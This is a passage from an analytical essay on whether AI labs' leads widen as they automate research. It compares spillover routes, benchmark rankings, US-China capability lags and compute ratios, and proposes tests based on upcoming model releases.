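Much of this knowledge can flow to the leader, especially when smaller labs release their models. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Chinese researchers accounted for 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, and American labs can read all of these papers.

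A route narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. Ho cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10 per cent. That is a substantial benefit, but the estimate doesn't show whether followers gain more than leaders.

| Route | What passes | How soon | Likely effect of automation | Can the leader gain too? |
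|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a released model | AI research labour | From release, often weeks or months after internal use begins | Access becomes more valuable, and labs have more reason to withhold it | Yes, if a rival's model is better at some tasks |
| Distillation | Capability | Copying can start within a day, but training takes longer | Narrows if the best models stay internal and reinforcement learning matters more | Yes, mostly from open models |
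| News that something works | Knowledge that it is possible | At once, with weeks or months to reproduce it | Faster reproduction for labs with enough experiment compute | Yes |
| Papers | Methods | On publication | Faster testing of each paper, but perhaps fewer papers | Yes, and more so with more chips |
| Open weights | Capability and the model's design | On release | More useful as open models become able to do research | Yes |
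| Theft | Capability, and methods if code or logs are taken | As soon as the thief can run the model or read the files | More to steal in one place, but stronger security | Little to gain from labs that are behind |
| Required disclosure | Mostly risks and incidents | Depends on the law | More demand for it, and more commercial resistance | Yes, but it would learn few methods |

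## Whether gaps between labs have widened so far

If leads reinforce themselves, gaps between labs should widen as the labs automate, even if their relative compute stays the same. If experiments are the bottleneck, gaps should track differences in compute, and a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips should stay far behind until it gets more. If ideas keep spreading, followers should stay a few months behind, even with far fewer chips.

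The gap between labs can be measured in capability or in time. If the whole field speeds up, the gap in capability can widen while the lag in months stays the same, as in the two-lab model. A lengthening lag is therefore better evidence of a self-reinforcing lead than a growing gap in scores.

### First place among the leaders

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides the longest consistent record. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

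In those data, first place passed from one company to another five times. Google DeepMind took it from OpenAI in March 2025 and again in November 2025, but held it for only 16 and 23 days. Anthropic took it in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI regained it in September with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic took it back on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with 169 for Astra. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly drew level, and the two models now top the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

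Individual models also lead for less time than they used to. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 was first for about a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. But this is partly because labs release models more often. In 2025 and the first half of 2026, OpenAI beat its own record six times.

Some changes of leader are also too small to trust. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the September data but trailed it by 0.3 in an earlier edition of the index. Epoch AI first scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 and later at 169. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that at the time of the first score Astra led in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The order of the November models also depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the Artificial Analysis (2026)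 index but first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and AI research. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) still rated the model poor at software engineering.

The margin between OpenAI and Anthropic has no clear trend. OpenAI's best model was 5.6 points ahead in August 2025, 1.2 ahead in early February 2026 and 5.8 ahead in late April, but slightly behind by June. The two labs report the heaviest use of AI to do research, but their near-tie doesn't test whether leads reinforce themselves, because they have similar amounts of compute and automated at about the same time. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as many chips as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Without spillover between labs, that ratio would put Anthropic about four months behind, or 4 to 5 points, which is less than the margin has moved from one release to the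 next.

### The rest of the field

The September data also show how far each developer's best model was behind the leader in the middle of August in two successive years:

| Developer | Points behind, August 2025 | Points behind, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 5.6 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| xAI | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Alibaba | 5.2 | 6.1 |
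| Moonshot AI | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek | 8.0 | 7.3 |

Some developers fell behind and others caught up. In August 2026, Moonshot's best model was level with Google DeepMind's and ahead of xAI's and Meta's, even though American companies have far better access to chips. Google's entry was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its smaller and cheaper line of models, so the table may understate what Google could do.

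Compute is clearly not the only thing that determines a lab's position. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points more. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a newsletter essay from spring 2026, says that Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, yet can't keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. The essay attributes those two labs' success to a feedback loop of investment, customers and talented staff that began before AI could do much research. If the essay is right, a growing gap between them and everyone else would not by itself show that automated research had caused it.

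### Chinese and open models

Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about three months and 7 points behind. Its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, was four months and 8 points. The difference is small, and the two estimates cover different periods.

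At 14 points a year, 8 points would be worth about seven months, not four. Lags depend on how the analyst treats the jumps between releases. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three methods: compare a follower with the next frontier model below its score, compare it with the next one above, or fit a smooth line to the frontier. Applying the first and third to Epoch AI's September data gives the following lags for some of the models that set a Chinese record:

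| Model | Released | ECI score | Months since the last frontier model it beat | Months behind the frontier's trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
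| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

On both methods, the lag grew until the spring of 2026 and then shrank. That fits a remark by Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, which Epoch AI quoted in April, that the gap might actually be widening. It also fits later figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, which put the performance gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the gap was about 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

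Percentages from different sources aren't comparable, though. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March (Caixin Global, 2026), when Bloomberg's measure was still much higher. Stanford also found that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, which never happened on Epoch AI's index.

The date when open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo differs by a year depending on the test. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's open model Llama 2 had matched it by July 2023. On four tests combined by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 scored 40 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 76, and open models didn't catch up until July 2024. Expert estimates of how far behind China is also vary. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, whereas Second Thoughts suggests about eight, arguing that Chinese models do better on benchmarks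 than in real use.

### What a tenfold compute gap should cost

Compute gaps are much larger than these lags suggest. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the overall American compute advantage at around tenfold and the resulting lead at about seven months.

The two-lab model without spillover implies a much longer lead. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the formula for a constant lag gives

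lag = ln(10) / ln(3.3) = 1.9 years, or 23 months

The measured lag is only about a quarter to a third of that, roughly what the formula gives for a twofold gap.

If every lab instead gets the same algorithms at once, a follower needs less time to catch up, because better algorithms make up for some of its missing chips. The lag is then ln(10) divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute:

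| Assumption | Yearly growth used in the formula | Lag from a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithms spread | 3.3-fold | 23 months |
| All algorithms spread at once, and efficiency grows threefold a year | 9.9-fold | 12 months |
| All algorithms spread at once, and efficiency grows tenfold a year | 33-fold | 8 months |

The measured lags, mostly five to eight months in 2026, are close to the last row or below it. This is the strongest evidence that ideas were still spreading. Either algorithms improve very fast and reach Chinese labs almost at once, or Chinese labs also gain capability directly, for instance by training on American models' outputs. Anson Ho guesses that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold, which would explain much of the difference. But Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that analysts don't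 think copying is the only explanation, and also describes Chinese labs as more efficient.

The tenfold figure may also overstate the gap in research compute, because American labs use many of their chips to serve customers. If the ratio for research were fivefold, the formula without spillover would give a lag of 16 months, and if it were threefold, 11 months. Both are longer than most of the measured lags. The formula also assumes that the ratio has held steady for years. If the gap in compute opened recently, the lag may not have reached its full length yet.

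Training runs show the same mismatch. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, but Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it less than six months after GPT-5 came out.

### Why the record is too early

Chinese developers' lag has shrunk since March, but this doesn't show that ideas will keep spreading once labs automate research, because a lag measured in the summer of 2026 is based on older frontier models. OpenAI's agents began to work more hours than its people only in June 2026. When Kimi K3 came out in July, the most recent frontier model it beat was GPT-5.3 Codex, from February. Chinese developers had not yet matched the models of the summer and autumn, which are the first that heavy use of AI researchers could have improved much.

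The frontier may have sped up since then. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90 per cent interval extending up to about 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. One model isn't enough to establish a new trend, and a scoring change like the one that raised GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169 could account for three points of the rise.

Even a large speed-up takes time to show in the gaps between labs. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the faster pace had begun in July, Anthropic would have gained about four extra months of progress by November, or roughly 5 points. OpenAI's margin over Anthropic grew by almost as much between February and April 2026, then disappeared by June.

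Public scores also leave out unreleased models. If American labs started holding new models back for three months longer while Chinese labs still released theirs immediately, the measured lag would shrink by three months even though the Chinese labs had not caught up. The employees' accounts of much stronger unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the true gap may be larger than the public one. These accounts don't show whether the gap has grown, because nobody outside the labs has a comparable record of internal models from a year earlier.

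Compute ratios between labs also change over time. Ho guessed in April, without much confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs hadn't changed much, which would explain why the capability gap hadn't either. He thought American data centres could widen the compute gap in the next few years, although Chinese labs might smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. Ratios between American companies are changing too. Second Thoughts reports that xAI was handing its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. If Anthropic then pulled further ahead of xAI, the transferred compute could explain it without automation.

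Benchmarks also stop separating models once scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The gap in scores shrinks as both labs near the maximum, even if the trailing lab is as many months behind as before. Epoch AI's index reduces this problem by combining tests of different difficulty, but it still needs tests that the best models can fail. The index also doesn't measure everything that matters in research. Hong tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

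### What the next releases could show

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If the Chinese lag stays at five to seven months, a Chinese model should match Astra between February and April 2027 and Fable 5.2 between April and June. Epoch AI revises its scores, so the comparison should take every model's score from the same edition.

If a lab's lead were self-reinforcing, its rivals would take longer to match each new release even while the compute ratio stayed the same. For example, Chinese models might take eight months to match Astra, eleven to match Fable 5.2 and longer still to match the next leading model. A single delay wouldn't be enough to show this, because a lab that automates first gets a one-off gain even if its lead doesn't compound.

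If compute determines the gaps between labs, a change in the ratio of two labs' compute should later change the lag between them. In the model without spillover, each doubling of that ratio eventually adds seven months to the lag, whether or not the labs automate their research. A lab with many chips but a weak position, such as Google DeepMind, should also move up as automated researchers make up for the staff and organisation it has lacked. If ideas keep spreading between labs, Chinese models should stay five to seven months behind even as American labs automate more of their research and build more data centres.

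Comparing American labs with each other could be a cleaner test than comparing them with Chinese labs, because export controls don't affect the ratio of their compute. The ideal pair would have about the same number of chips for research but automate their research to very different degrees. If the lab that automated more pulled further ahead over several releases, that would be good evidence for a self-reinforcing lead. The labs would also have to disclose when they began using each model internally, so that outsiders could measure the lead from those dates and rule out an effect of release policy.
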